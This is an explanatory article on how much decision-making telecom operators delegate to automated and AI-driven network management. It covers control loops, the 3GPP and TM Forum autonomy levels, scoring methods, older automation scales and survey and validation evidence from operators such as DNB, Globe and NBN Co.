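# Human oversight of self-managing networks: how much autonomy should operators delegate to AI?

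## What is a self-managing network?

A self-managing network is a telecommunications network whose management software does some of the work that engineers once did by hand, such as measuring performance, diagnosing problems, and choosing and applying remedies. The telecom industry usually calls this an "autonomous network" and grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the software does everything. An operator, the company that runs a network, can automate one task and leave another to its engineers, so it has to choose which decisions to hand over and how to supervise them.

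### The parts of a network

A phone call crosses several parts of an operator's network, and a fault does more damage in some parts than in others. The UK communications regulator Ofcom sets out the usual division in its *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024). The access network is nearest the customer. For mobile customers, this is the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones. Each base station covers one or more areas called cells. A transport network of fibre and microwave links, routers and switches gathers traffic from many RAN sites and carries it to the core. The core occupies a small number of sites, which hold the functions every customer depends on, such as the databases that authenticate subscribers and the platforms that connect voice calls.

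According to Ofcom, networks have 100 to 1,000 times as many sites that gather traffic as core sites. Many base stations have only one connection to the rest of the network, so a single fault can cut one off, but few customers lose service when that happens. A fault in the core can affect every customer, so operators give core sites spare equipment and separate cable routes.

Operators increasingly run core functions as software on ordinary servers, in their own data centres or a cloud provider's, instead of on dedicated hardware. This saves money but puts more services on the same machines, and Ofcom warns that failures can therefore have wider effects.

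The management plane spans all these parts and consists of the systems and connections through which engineers and software configure equipment, update it and read its condition. Management traffic mostly travels over the network it manages, so a bad change can cut engineers off from the equipment they need to repair. Operators often keep a separate connection to key devices for that reason. Staff in a network operations centre (NOC) monitor alarms and performance around the clock, pick out the events that matter, and log, rank and escalate incidents.

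### How a change normally reaches the network

An engineering team that wants a new setting on all its base stations first writes a method of procedure, a step-by-step script for running checks, saving a snapshot of the existing configuration, making the change and running more checks. *A Composition Framework for Change Management*, by Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues at the US operator AT&T (2021), describes what usually follows. The team tests the procedure in a laboratory and then tries it on a small part of the live network. It compares performance, failures and alarms before and after the trial to decide whether to make the change everywhere.

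Planners then book the work into maintenance windows, typically midnight to 6 a.m. local time, and stagger it so that too many sites are not down together. They also have to look for hidden dependencies. If one team updates network software while another works on the server that hosts its backup, both copies can go down at once. When performance drops during the roll-out, the operations team halts it and either patches the fault or rolls the equipment back to its earlier state. Ofcom's guidance also suggests that anyone reviewing a change ask whether it has been tested at full load in a realistic environment, whether the timing avoids busy hours, and which test results will count as success.

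Rolling out a change across a large network takes time. In the network that Mahimkar and colleagues studied, configuration changes made up about two thirds of all change activity, and each needed 35 maintenance windows on average to reach more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. A software upgrade needed 63. A slow rollout lets operators learn how a change behaves, but some changes that did well in the field trial still had unexpected effects across the whole network because local configurations vary so much. On one day in their data, download speeds rose on one radio frequency and fell on two others, which a combined average could have hidden.

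### The control loop

Maintenance windows suit planned work, but they don't help when a cell beside a railway station fills up at six in the evening and empties by eight.

Engineers think of such problems in terms of a control loop, a repeated cycle that moves a measured quantity towards a goal. The standard telecom definition comes from 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, in *5G; LTE; Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2022), published by the European standards institute ETSI. The cycle has four steps: monitor, analyse, decide and execute.

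The station cell can be managed as an open loop, in which a person takes part in each cycle. Monitoring shows that the cell has almost no radio capacity left and that downloads have slowed. Analysis shows that phones at the cell's edge could use a neighbouring cell with spare capacity. The management system presents both findings to a supervisor in the NOC (the engineer who watches, approves or overrides automated decisions). The supervisor decides to adjust the handover threshold, the signal level at which a phone moves to the next cell, and the system sends the new setting to the base station. New measurements then show whether the change helped. According to ETSI's specification, the length of the cycle depends on whether a person is available and how quickly that person reacts. If the supervisor is busy with a cut fibre, rush hour may end before anyone adjusts the threshold.

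In a closed loop, the supervisor stays outside the loop and sets a goal in advance, such as keeping the cell below 80 per cent of its capacity, along with limits on how far the threshold may move. The software then measures, analyses, decides and executes by itself, every few minutes if necessary. If service does not improve, it can make another adjustment or roll back to the previous configuration. If the cell is still full when the software runs out of permitted adjustments, it must inform a person, who may take over the decisions, making the loop open again.

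With a closed loop, engineers review the loop itself rather than each change it makes. They do this during what the specification calls preparation and commissioning, when they design the loop, collect its goals and let the network settle before normal operation begins. Their approval then covers thousands of later actions that they will never see individually. A new threshold, for example, no longer goes through a laboratory test, a field trial and a night-time window.

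The word "open" can be confusing because it has a second meaning. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-loop automation" for a script that runs its steps without checking the result, whether or not a person is present. The 3GPP sense, with a person inside the cycle, is more useful for questions of oversight.

Two further phrases describe the supervisor's role. With a human in the loop, the software works out the new threshold for the station cell and waits for the supervisor to approve it. This is a kind of open loop, since every cycle needs a person. With a human on the loop, the software applies the threshold at once, while the supervisor watches and can stop or reverse it. This is a closed loop under supervision, and it protects customers only if the supervisor notices trouble in time.

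An intent states the result wanted without specifying steps, thresholds or cells, for example "commuters at the station should be able to stream video without interruption between five and eight". According to Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Rapporteur cleanup* (2024), a working draft for 3GPP, the intent can define what counts as good performance, and closed loops are one means of achieving it. Software has to translate between the intent and the closed loops, and a supervisor who checks only the wording of the intent will not see an error in the translation.

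The station's loop runs alongside others, and they can conflict. The same draft from Nokia describes conflicts in which a loop that saves energy worsens the handover performance that another loop is meant to improve. At the station, an energy-saving loop might put the neighbouring cell to sleep just as the congestion loop sends phones to it, even though both loops are working as designed. The draft proposes a coordinating function above the loops, which adds another automated decision for someone to oversee.

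### Sixty years of handing over tasks

In 1962, AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York that gave its staff a near-real-time view of long-distance switching and routing. Zhang and colleagues consider it an early milestone toward the modern network operations center (NOC). Over the following decades, alarms with fixed thresholds took over some of the monitoring, and scripts ran routine commands. People still handled diagnosis and any high-impact changes.

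The larger ambition came from computing. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) of IBM proposed systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves, given high-level objectives from an administrator. Each component would have a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, nearly the same four steps as in the telecom loop. Kephart and Chess expected machines to take over the choice of low-level actions gradually. Software would first collect information for people, then advise them, and later make and act on lower-level decisions as the technology improved and people trusted it more.

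Self-organising networks brought a modest version of this to 4G and 5G radio. Software took over the tuning of individual cells, as in the congestion loop at the station, but engineers still configured the loops and decided their logic. ETSI's working group on automation notes in *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023) that such loops regulate the network without learning, and keep the same logic whatever the results of their actions. Cognitive networks are meant to remove that limit. In the group's account, software first takes over configuring the loops for different circumstances, and later the loops learn from the results of their actions. A cognitive loop at the station could learn that the Friday crowd comes early. It could also learn something false, and the engineers would then be supervising different logic from the logic they approved.

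Software-defined networking moved routing decisions from individual devices to central controllers, which can calculate routes for a whole network at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google's B4, a controller that optimises traffic against explicit objectives and carries out its decisions within a limited scope.

"Zero-touch" management aimed to automate not just single loops but the entire life of a service, from planning and ordering to monitoring and repair. Most of the work to be handed over was passing jobs between teams and between parts of the network. In *Autonomous Networks, supporting tomorrow's ICT business*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) promised customers "zero wait, zero touch and zero trouble". This was a goal, as they also wrote that planning and managing this mix of services had until very recently been largely manual.

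The newest systems are AI agents, which use a language model to plan several steps and call on tools to carry them out. They take over the work of interpreting requests in ordinary language, gathering logs and records of past incidents, proposing diagnoses and drafting changes. Zhang and colleagues find that in network operations the authority to execute mostly remains outside the model, with controllers, verification tools and approval procedures. Such an agent may draw on far more knowledge than the simple loop at the station but have less power, because the loop can change a live cell while the agent can only suggest changes. A system's authority is separate from its capability, so an operator can decide what the system may do before its capabilities have settled.

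### Why operators want it, and why delegation is hard

Scale is the plainest reason. In the network that Mahimkar and colleagues studied, which had hundreds of thousands of pieces of equipment, the number of changes each day equalled 10 to 20 per cent of that total. Large operators also run hundreds of different types of equipment, often with different commands for the same job. No plausible number of engineers could carefully review every change. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a long-distance network that performs more than a million operations a year with less than 0.5 per cent human involvement and no major incidents. An orchestrator moves traffic away from a device before work begins and runs health checks before the work, after it, and again once the device is back in service. If the percentage refers to operations, people still intervene in up to 5,000 of every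 million, which Subraveti considers too many.

Speed matters for the station cell, and it matters more in the cloud, where software functions start, stop and move far more often than hardware did. Ofcom calls automation essential in the cloud because older ways of running a network would typically not be possible there. The evidence on cost is weaker. Bai and colleagues list lower operating costs among the benefits, but they were writing on behalf of operators and equipment makers with an interest in the idea, and they expected savings but did not measure them.

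However, mobile networks also carry emergency calls. In 2023, according to Ofcom, 79 per cent of calls to the UK's emergency services came from mobile phones, up from 74 per cent in 2021. A failed experiment in the network can stop someone from reaching an ambulance. Ofcom accepts that automation may prevent faults or restore service sooner, but warns of "catastrophic network failure" if the software or its logic is wrong. It revised its resilience guidance in June 2026. ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026) found that the notable new text concerned backup power at mobile sites, while Comms Council UK's *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026) lists the risks of automation and AI among the subjects covered, along with accountability from board level down.

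The danger comes partly from how many cells an automated change can affect. An engineer who enters a wrong threshold by hand disrupts service in one cell, but software can apply the same threshold to 60,000 cells in an evening and disrupt service across a country, even though single faults in this part of the network are supposed to have small effects. Operators stagger roll-outs to prevent this, but a fast control loop with wide authority can bypass that safeguard unless its designers build in an equivalent.

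Mistakes in the goal are even harder to contain. Kephart and Chess expected self-management to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying what they wanted. Suppose the goal for the station cell rewards low congestion but doesn't account for dropped calls. The loop could meet its target by pushing phones towards a neighbouring cell that barely receives their signal. The display would show low congestion, and a supervisor who traced the dropped calls would find every adjustment within its limits.

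## What do the levels of autonomy mean?

An autonomy level grades how people and software divide the work of running a network. 3GPP's definition, which appears in ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), covers five tasks. Four are the steps of the control loop, with monitoring called "awareness". The fifth is intent handling, which means translating the operator's goal into rules for the loop and later checking whether the network met the goal. Each level assigns each task to people, the system or both.

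| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 Preliminary | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 Intermediate | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 Advanced | System | System | System | System | Shared |
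| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

"People" includes engineers using software tools, so level 0 does not mean working without computers. As the levels rise, software takes over execution first, then awareness, then analysis and decision together, and finally intent handling. Engineers can easily write down how to carry out a command, but writing down everything an operator wants from its network is much harder.

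A level applies to one kind of work in one part of the network. 3GPP defines levels for installing base stations, repairing faults and optimising performance, but not for planning. It also distinguishes control loops inside a single device from those that cover one domain, such as the radio network, and those that cover several. Loops that cover several domains are harder to automate because the software must coordinate the domains. An operator could be at level 4 for adjusting radio coverage and at level 1 for repairing faults in its core, so a single level for the whole network summarises many separate levels.

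TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, uses a similar scale. The table in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) matches 3GPP's cell for cell but adds a row that limits levels 1 to 4 to selected scenarios and extends level 5 to all of them. The written descriptions differ more, because TM Forum ties each level partly to breadth. Level 2 covers specific units, level 3 certain domains, and level 4 work that crosses domains. A loop that handled every radio fault by itself, but nothing outside the radio network, would meet 3GPP's table for level 4 but not TM Forum's description. TM Forum also says that level 4 requires AI, whereas 3GPP accepts fixed rules as one means to autonomy.

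Even TM Forum's wording varies between documents. In the 2024 blueprint, level 2 loops follow fixed rules. ETSI's *Fixed Network Autonomous Network level definition and evaluation* (2025), which reproduces TM Forum's table for fibre networks, describes level 2 loops as relying on an AI model. It also places intent-driven loops at level 3, whereas 3GPP places them at level 4.

### One repair at six levels

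Suppose a faulty software update stops a base station from carrying calls, and the fix is to restore the previous version. 3GPP divides fault repair into eleven tasks, from collecting alarms to checking whether repairs meet the operator's targets, and assigns them separately for each level of autonomy.

At level 0, the engineer on the night shift is responsible for all eleven. The engineer gathers alarms and performance figures, works out which matter, traces the fault to the new software, chooses the remedy and enters the commands.

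At Level 1, the system uses rules written by engineers to filter out redundant alarms, since one fault can set off many related ones. It also collects some of the data and, once the engineer has specified what to do, can restart equipment, switch to a spare or restore earlier software. The engineer still has to recognise, locate and explain the fault and choose the remedy.

At level 2, the system recognises the fault by itself and identifies its type and the equipment affected. The engineer no longer has to search for the failed station, but still has to find out why it failed and decide whether to restore the old software, try a restart or wait until morning.

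The engineer's job at level 3 depends on the fault. The system looks for the root cause, again using rules from the engineers, and for certain faults it can also compare remedies, choose one and apply it. If failed updates are among those faults, the station may be working again before anyone in the NOC has looked at it. For other faults, the engineer receives a diagnosis and decides what to do. People also set the targets for repair times and check whether the network meets them.

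At level 4, the system diagnoses the fault, chooses the rollback and carries it out without a person. It may also have predicted the failure. In some scenarios, it derives its own rules for diagnosis and repair from a goal, such as restoring failed stations within thirty minutes, and evaluates whether it is meeting that goal. The engineer sets the goal and supplies guidance on how to interpret it.

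A level 5 system needs no such guidance. The engineer may still supervise its repairs, but 3GPP makes this optional.

Even at level 5, someone may have to drive to the site. Software cannot replace a burned-out board if the station has no spare. 3GPP leaves such physical repairs out of its grading, so a level 5 network could still employ plenty of technicians. TM Forum does count site work, and expects a technician with an AI assistant to finish the job in a single visit at level 4 and robots, in principle, to take over at level 5.

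### Handing over the decision

The largest change for oversight comes between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, people still take part in decisions about individual repairs, but at level 4 the system makes those decisions and people take part only in intent handling. TM Forum describes this as a move from systems that assist humans to humans who assist machines.

People have less to do at level 4, but the work that remains is not easy. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from its working group on automation, compares it to replacing a cleaner with a robot. The employer could tell the robot where to sweep, what kinds of dirt to remove, or how the room should look afterwards, and it is not obvious which instruction is best. A network has many goals at once, and the group thinks it is still very difficult to specify how a system should weigh them as conditions change.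 TM Forum also warns that a level 4 system may be unable to resolve a conflict between its loops. Machines would set priorities themselves only at level 5, for example by deciding whether customers' experience matters more than the network's carbon footprint. TM Forum expects some operators to stop short of level 5 because they don't want to exclude people completely.

Handing over decisions can also make a network less predictable if the software is cognitive and can change its own logic. ETSI's working group gives the example of a customer's video that stutters while every performance indicator looks normal. A fixed loop has no response to this, but an autonomous system would reason about possible causes and redesign the loop. Since 3GPP's table records only who performs each task, a network with fixed rules and one that rewrites its own rules could both be at level 4, even though engineers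 could predict the first far better.

### Who has the last word?

3GPP specifies that, at every level, a decision a person has reviewed prevails over a conflicting one from the system. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to review decisions. When a level 4 system restores the old software within seconds, there is no human decision for it to conflict with. The rule protects customers only if the operator has also given supervisors a way to pause or reverse the action in time.

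The same standard gives little detail on what supervisors should be able to see and change at level 4. For levels 1 to 3, ETSI's text lists functions the management system must offer. At level 3, for example, authorised users must be able to set the rules for choosing a repair and to obtain the root cause and the recommended remedy. The 2024 text specifies no additional requirements for level 4, even though people stop making the individual decisions at that level.

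Shared tasks leave even more room for interpretation. According to 3GPP, how people and the system collaborate depends on the scenario, and its general framework does not settle it. Two level 3 schemes divide decisions quite differently. In 3GPP's scheme for fault repair, the system decides alone on certain faults and people decide on the rest, so a supervisor may find out about a repair only after it has happened. In ETSI's scheme for planning optical networks, the system evaluates the options and makes suggestions, but a person makes every decision.

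"System" can be ambiguous as well. Both tables assign execution entirely to the system from level 2 upwards. Yet in ETSI's scheme for optimising home broadband and access networks, at level 2 a person has to trigger the system before it carries out a change, which works much like an approval gate.

TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management also keeps people involved in some decisions, despite the table's "System" entries. The system should repair faults automatically wherever it can do so remotely, but "certain" repairs and high-risk commands need manual review. The target doesn't define either group, so each operator has to decide what to review. To meet the target, the system must also handle at least 90 per cent of sub-scenarios (kinds of fault) automatically. People may still handle the rest, which may well include the most dangerous faults.

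### How a network gets its score

3GPP defined the levels but did not clearly describe how to assess a network against them, as a later 3GPP study acknowledges (ETSI, 2025). The study suggests that assessors first choose one operation in one domain, such as optimising coverage in a 5G radio network. They then match the operator's workflow to 3GPP's standard tasks and compare who performs each task with the level definitions. In the study's example, the radio network's software collects coverage data, uses rules set by people to find problems and their causes, and applies the changes. People still choose the changes, so the operation is rated level 2.

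TM Forum has turned this comparison into a questionnaire. Its *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* breaks operational processes into tasks and sets criteria for each. One sample question in the 2024 blueprint is whether the system can collect data about radio faults automatically. The four answers, from most to least automated, are that the system collects the data fully automatically, collects it by rules that people have defined, collects items that people select, or helps people gather the data themselves. The question has a weight of 5 per cent.

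Assessors then have to combine the answers. ETSI's report on fixed networks offers a weighted average as one method. Each task receives a whole-number score from 0 to 5, with anything in between rounded down. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, the score for a scenario is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The same calculation combines several scenarios into a score for the whole operation. The operator chooses the weights at both stages, perhaps according to how important or difficult each task is.

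An average like this can conceal a manual step. Suppose that in base station repair the system performs four of the tasks at level 4, but an engineer has to choose every remedy. That manual decision can still score 2, because the tables leave decisions to people all the way up to level 2. The total then depends on how much the operator thinks decisions should count:

| Task | Score | Equal weights | Decision counts less | Decision counts more |
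|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Awareness | 4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Analysis | 4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Decision | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Intent handling | 4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | **3.6** | **3.8** | **3.2** |

A strict reading of 3GPP's table would put this operation at level 2, because the system must share in decisions from level 3 onwards. The average can be as high as 3.8, and few readers would guess from it that every repair has to wait for an engineer.

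The average can also understate how much the software decides on its own, which is more worrying. If decision-making scores 4 and the other four tasks score 2, equal weights give an average of 2.4. That figure would hide the fact that the software chooses repairs without approval, possibly using incomplete data. ETSI's method scores each task separately, so the operator can see the imbalance, but outsiders can't if the operator publishes only the overall score.

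TM Forum has acknowledged weaknesses in scoring. In 2024 it cautioned that operators' self-reported levels, typically for a whole network, did not allow a true comparison. It also had to refine its questionnaires after the first round of a pilot that year. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* describes the resulting two standard questionnaires, which cover fault management in radio and core networks, with more to follow. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* carries the announcement of a service that validates operators' assessments. Standard questions and outside checks should make it harder for an operator to overstate its level. Someone still has to judge how much a decision should count compared with an alarm filter, though, and a shared set of weights only applies the same judgement to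 every operator.

A level also doesn't measure how well the automation works. A system that misdiagnoses half the faults automates the analysis task as fully as one that diagnoses them all correctly. ETSI's 2025 study therefore proposes separate indicators of effectiveness, such as the average time to recover from a fault and the share of coverage problems whose cause the system finds by itself. In one of its invented examples, automation cuts recovery time from three hours to thirty minutes. These indicators measure speed and the rate of automation, but a supervisor deciding how far to trust the system would also need to know how often it chose the wrong repair.

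### Older scales of automation

The telecom levels have precursors in research on how people work with machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions, and at the highest, the computer decides what to do and whether to tell anyone. The middle levels are the most useful for network operators. At level 5, the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person time to stop the action, and at level 7, it acts and then reports what it did.

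For the failed base station, the rollback at those three levels would wait for the engineer's approval, start in ten minutes unless the engineer objected, or be reported to the engineer only afterwards. The telecom tables have only "shared" and "system" to cover all three. Sheridan and Verplank's scale is therefore more precise than 3GPP's about the engineer's role in the decision.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These are nearly the same as four of the telecom columns. But the model lets each function have its own level, so designers can automate analysis heavily and decisions lightly. Designers were to choose each level according to how the automation affects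 people's performance, how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. The telecom scale allows only six combinations, and the base station with excellent diagnosis and manual decisions does not fit any of them.

The most similar scale is the one for self-driving cars that SAE International, an engineering association, first published in 2014. It also runs from 0 to 5, and TM Forum's labels for levels 2 to 5 (partial, conditional, high and full) are the same as SAE's. The resemblance can mislead, because SAE's levels also specify who must respond when the automation reaches its limits, and the telecom tables have no column for this. A level 3 car can prompt its driver to take over, while a level 4 car must reach a safe state by itself, within the conditions it was designed for. TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management allows the system to call in staff for a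 manual takeover, which an SAE level 4 car must not depend on. A network also has no equivalent of pulling over, because customers lose service as soon as it stops.

### One number or several?

The main objection to the telecom levels is that they combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. 3GPP defines a level as a description of "autonomy capabilities", but Zhang and colleagues read TM Forum's levels as a rough measure of how much authority people have transferred to the system. The two often match, but they differ if an operator buys software that can repair base stations unaided and then requires approval for every repair. Under the definitions, an assessor could rate this arrangement level 4 based on the software's abilities, or level 3 or lower based on how staff use it.

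Some alternatives put more emphasis on capability. Recommendation Y.3173 (2020) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) grades a network's "intelligence", also from 0 to 5 and across five similar tasks. ETSI's group on Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI) works on management systems that use knowledge of their context to choose policies. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of standards, both ENI and the ITU series that includes Y.3173 emphasise knowledge most. ENI only partly covers the transfer of authority, and the ITU series only implies it. A network could therefore receive a high intelligence grade even if its engineers approved every action.

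Zhang and colleagues propose to replace the single grade with five. Their framework describes separately how a system makes decisions, how it adapts, what it knows, how it communicates with people and other systems, and how much control it has. The scale for control, which they call control delegation, has five rungs, and the base station repair shows how they differ:

| Rung | Authority | Repairing the base station |
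|---|---|---|
| C0 Manual operation | People select and approve all substantive actions | The engineer chooses the rollback, perhaps with a script to help |
| C1 Human in the loop | The system proposes and a person approves | The system recommends the rollback and waits |
| C2 Supervised control | The system handles routine cases and escalates risky or unclear ones | The system rolls back one station but asks before touching fifty |
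| C3 High delegation under constraints | The system acts across a broader scope without approval for each action | The system repairs stations across the region within set limits |
| C4 Self-governing | The system plans, acts and adapts under high-level goals | The operator asks for reliable coverage and the system does the rest |

Zhang and colleagues place Google's B4 traffic controller at C2. They place an AI assistant that only drafts network changes at C0 or C1, even though its knowledge is wider than the controller's. TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management fits C2 better than C3 because it still requires people to review high-risk commands.

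"Routine" and "high-risk" are no easier to define at rung C2 than in TM Forum's target, and Zhang and colleagues describe the positions they assign to systems as approximate. For the upper rungs, they also require evidence that the system's decisions, adaptability and knowledge are good enough for the work. They add that the ability to roll back a mistake cannot make up for poor knowledge of the network.

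The case for a single scale is that operators want to compare themselves with others. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Levels Evaluation Whitepaper* reports growing demand for tools that allow such comparisons worldwide. ETSI's fixed-network group adds that common levels help operators and suppliers plan products and choose technology. Five separate grades would slow all of this and would probably cause more arguments about each grade. These are good reasons to keep the levels, provided that operators compare the same operation in the same domain, using the same questions. TM Forum already limits its level tool in this way. According to its *Comparing AOMM and Autonomous Network Levels Evaluations* (2025), the tool assesses scenarios in particular domains, while a separate model measures the maturity of the whole enterprise.

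The defence does not justify using a level as permission to act. 3GPP's table has no column for blast radius, the number of customers, sites or services a wrong action could affect. Restoring old software on one rural base station and restoring it on the database that authenticates every subscriber could both be level 4 operations. An operator could keep the common scale and make authority clear by reporting a delegation rung beside each level, such as level 4 and C3 for the rural station and level 4 and C1 for the database.

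## How autonomous are operators' networks today?

Engineers still do much of the diagnosis and decision-making at most operators, but a small but growing number of operators have handed individual jobs to software. Estimates of the typical operator's autonomy level range from 1 or below to almost 3, partly because researchers ask about different things.

### Why the surveys disagree

TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for a report it released in March 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21 per cent said their companies operated at level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Even if the 125 had been a random sample of the industry, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Some companies supplied more than one respondent, so the percentages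 are shares of respondents, not of operators.

A survey by the consulting firm Accenture suggests much less autonomy. It put roughly 79 per cent of operators at level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's article *Accenture*. Tejas Rao of Accenture described their operations as "fairly manual", with some automation and assistance. In *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), its own account of what appears to be the same survey, Accenture says it questioned 250 senior executives in January and February 2026. This account omits the 79 per cent figure and places most operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, which seems inconsistent with level 0 or 1. It does confirm that people still carry out a large share of diagnosis, decisions and execution.

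The two surveys differ less than they appear to. If 21 per cent of TM Forum's respondents are at level 3 or above, about 79 per cent are below it, and the surveys differ on how far below. TM Forum puts most operators between levels 2 and 3. People make every decision at both levels 1 and 2, which differ mainly in execution. An executive might therefore answer 2 when thinking of the scripts that carry out commands, or 1 when thinking of the engineers who decide when to run them.

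The answer also depends on which work the respondent has in mind. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* compiles scores that 45 operators gave themselves with TM Forum's evaluation tool between 2024 and 2026. The average was 3.9 for saving energy, 2.7 for managing faults and 1.9 for change management, which covers everything from setting up services to upgrading equipment. An operator with those three scores could report almost level 4 for its best work, 2.8 on average, or level 1 if it used its weakest score and rounded down. Bain puts most operators at level 1 to 2 across the full range of their work. The averages probably overstate the industry's autonomy, since operators chose whether to take part and what to assess, and TM Forum considers the tool too subjective.

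Other surveys show the same effect. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6 per cent of operators reported having a highly autonomous network. In Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks*, 20 per cent reported level 4 or 5 "in select domains", which is a much easier standard to meet. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, which covers a report by the research arm of the mobile operators' association, puts more than two thirds of operators at level 2 or below and says most expect to reach level 4 around 2030. Only about a third of the executives in Accenture's survey expected level 4 or 5 by then.

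The low score for change management matters most for oversight, because a single upgrade or configuration change can affect the whole network. Bain attributes the score to old support systems, equipment from several suppliers, and data scattered across departments. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60 per cent of respondents called automation across domains very challenging, and 61 per cent said the same of data quality. Much of today's human involvement may therefore reflect what the software cannot yet do rather than a decision by operators about risk, and it could shrink as the software improves without anyone deciding that it should.

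### What a level 4 validation covers

TM Forum's validations give firmer evidence than surveys because an outside reviewer checks the operator's score. TM Forum's chief executive said at an event in November 2026 that level 4 certifications had risen over the past year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, with 87 per cent of them in Asia, as TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports. The programme also issues certificates for levels 2 and 3, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025), so the level matters when reading such announcements.

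A validated level of autonomy applies only to a specific part of a network's operations. Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a wholesale 5G network in Malaysia, obtained the first level 4 validation for service assurance in October 2025. According to its supplier, Ericsson (2025), the validation covered a single service, throughput management, which keeps data speeds at the required level. The software resolves conflicts between intents, tests possible remedies on a network digital twin (a model of the live network) and applies the best one. It had been running for two years when DNB obtained the validation. The validation did not cover fault repair, software upgrades or the planning of new sites.

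DNB extended its Level 4 autonomy to radio faults with a second validation in November 2026, according to Tanner in *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*. The validation covers equipment, communications and environmental problems, which are three of TM Forum's five fault categories. DNB told Voice&Data that these make up 98 per cent of its day-to-day incidents. The company also says it has kept human supervision, but does not say whether supervisors approve repairs in advance or only watch them.

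The two missing categories appear to be processing errors and security, judging by the list in TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on Globe, an operator in the Philippines. Processing errors include invalid parameters, and security faults include expired keys and unauthorised access attempts. Both kinds of fault are rare, but the 98 per cent is a share of incidents, not of customers affected. A failed power supply usually takes down one site, whereas an invalid parameter can spread to every cell that receives the same configuration.

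The assessment in Globe's report grades each of eight capabilities, from handling intent to carrying out repairs, on a scale of A to D for several categories of fault. Globe weighted the categories by how often they occurred. External power failures accounted for 42,720 of its 63,054 incidents between January and October 2025, so environmental faults received 70 per cent of the weight and security faults 2 per cent. With weights like these, an operator could handle its most dangerous faults badly and barely lower its total score if those faults were rare.

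Globe chose its own evidence too. For security, it submitted the case of an expired key, which had not occurred in those ten months. TM Forum's reviewer gave Globe the top grade for deciding on a remedy, although the evidence showed only a warning to the user. The reviewer did mark Globe down for execution. The first review lowered Globe's overall score to 3.23 from the 3.41 it had claimed.

The same report specifies where people remain involved. When a cell fails, Globe's software adjusts neighbouring cells to cover the gap and checks the result, without human approval. When the link between an antenna and its processing equipment fails, the software proposes remedies and waits for a person to confirm one. Even grade A for intent requires people to confirm the targets and policies that the system derives from the operator's goal. A network with a perfect score of 4.0 therefore still needs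 human approval for its targets and policies, though not for repairs.

Australia's NBN Co received a perfect score in June 2026 for a system that handles atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband. The service reaches 800,000 homes and businesses. According to Ericsson (2026), an AI agent predicts the disruption, finds its cause, applies a fix and can roll it back, without a person "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) advises readers to ask what falls outside that flow, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. It also cites research by TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. At these operators, level 4 means that people see fewer cases, only those the software could not handle.

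### What operators have handed over

T-Mobile US provides an example from outside the validation programme. When a winter storm cut power to more than a million electricity customers in January 2026, the operator's software made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep phones connected, its technology chief, John Saw, told an industry conference. Fierce Network does not report whether engineers approved the adjustments or could halt them. Individual approval seems unlikely, since one minute for each would have taken 500 hours of staff time. Any control supervisors had was probably over the whole process, through limits set beforehand or a way to stop it. Saw did not say how many customers would have lost service without the adjustments, so it is unclear how much they helped.

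Verizon's most recent step is narrower. Its software already manages handovers between radio technologies for fixed wireless customers without manual work, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). Verizon is now extending the software's controller across the United States and will test applications that detect faulty cells, explain causes and optimise settings. Explaining a cause leaves the decision to an engineer, but optimising settings may not, so applications on the same controller can have quite different amounts of authority.

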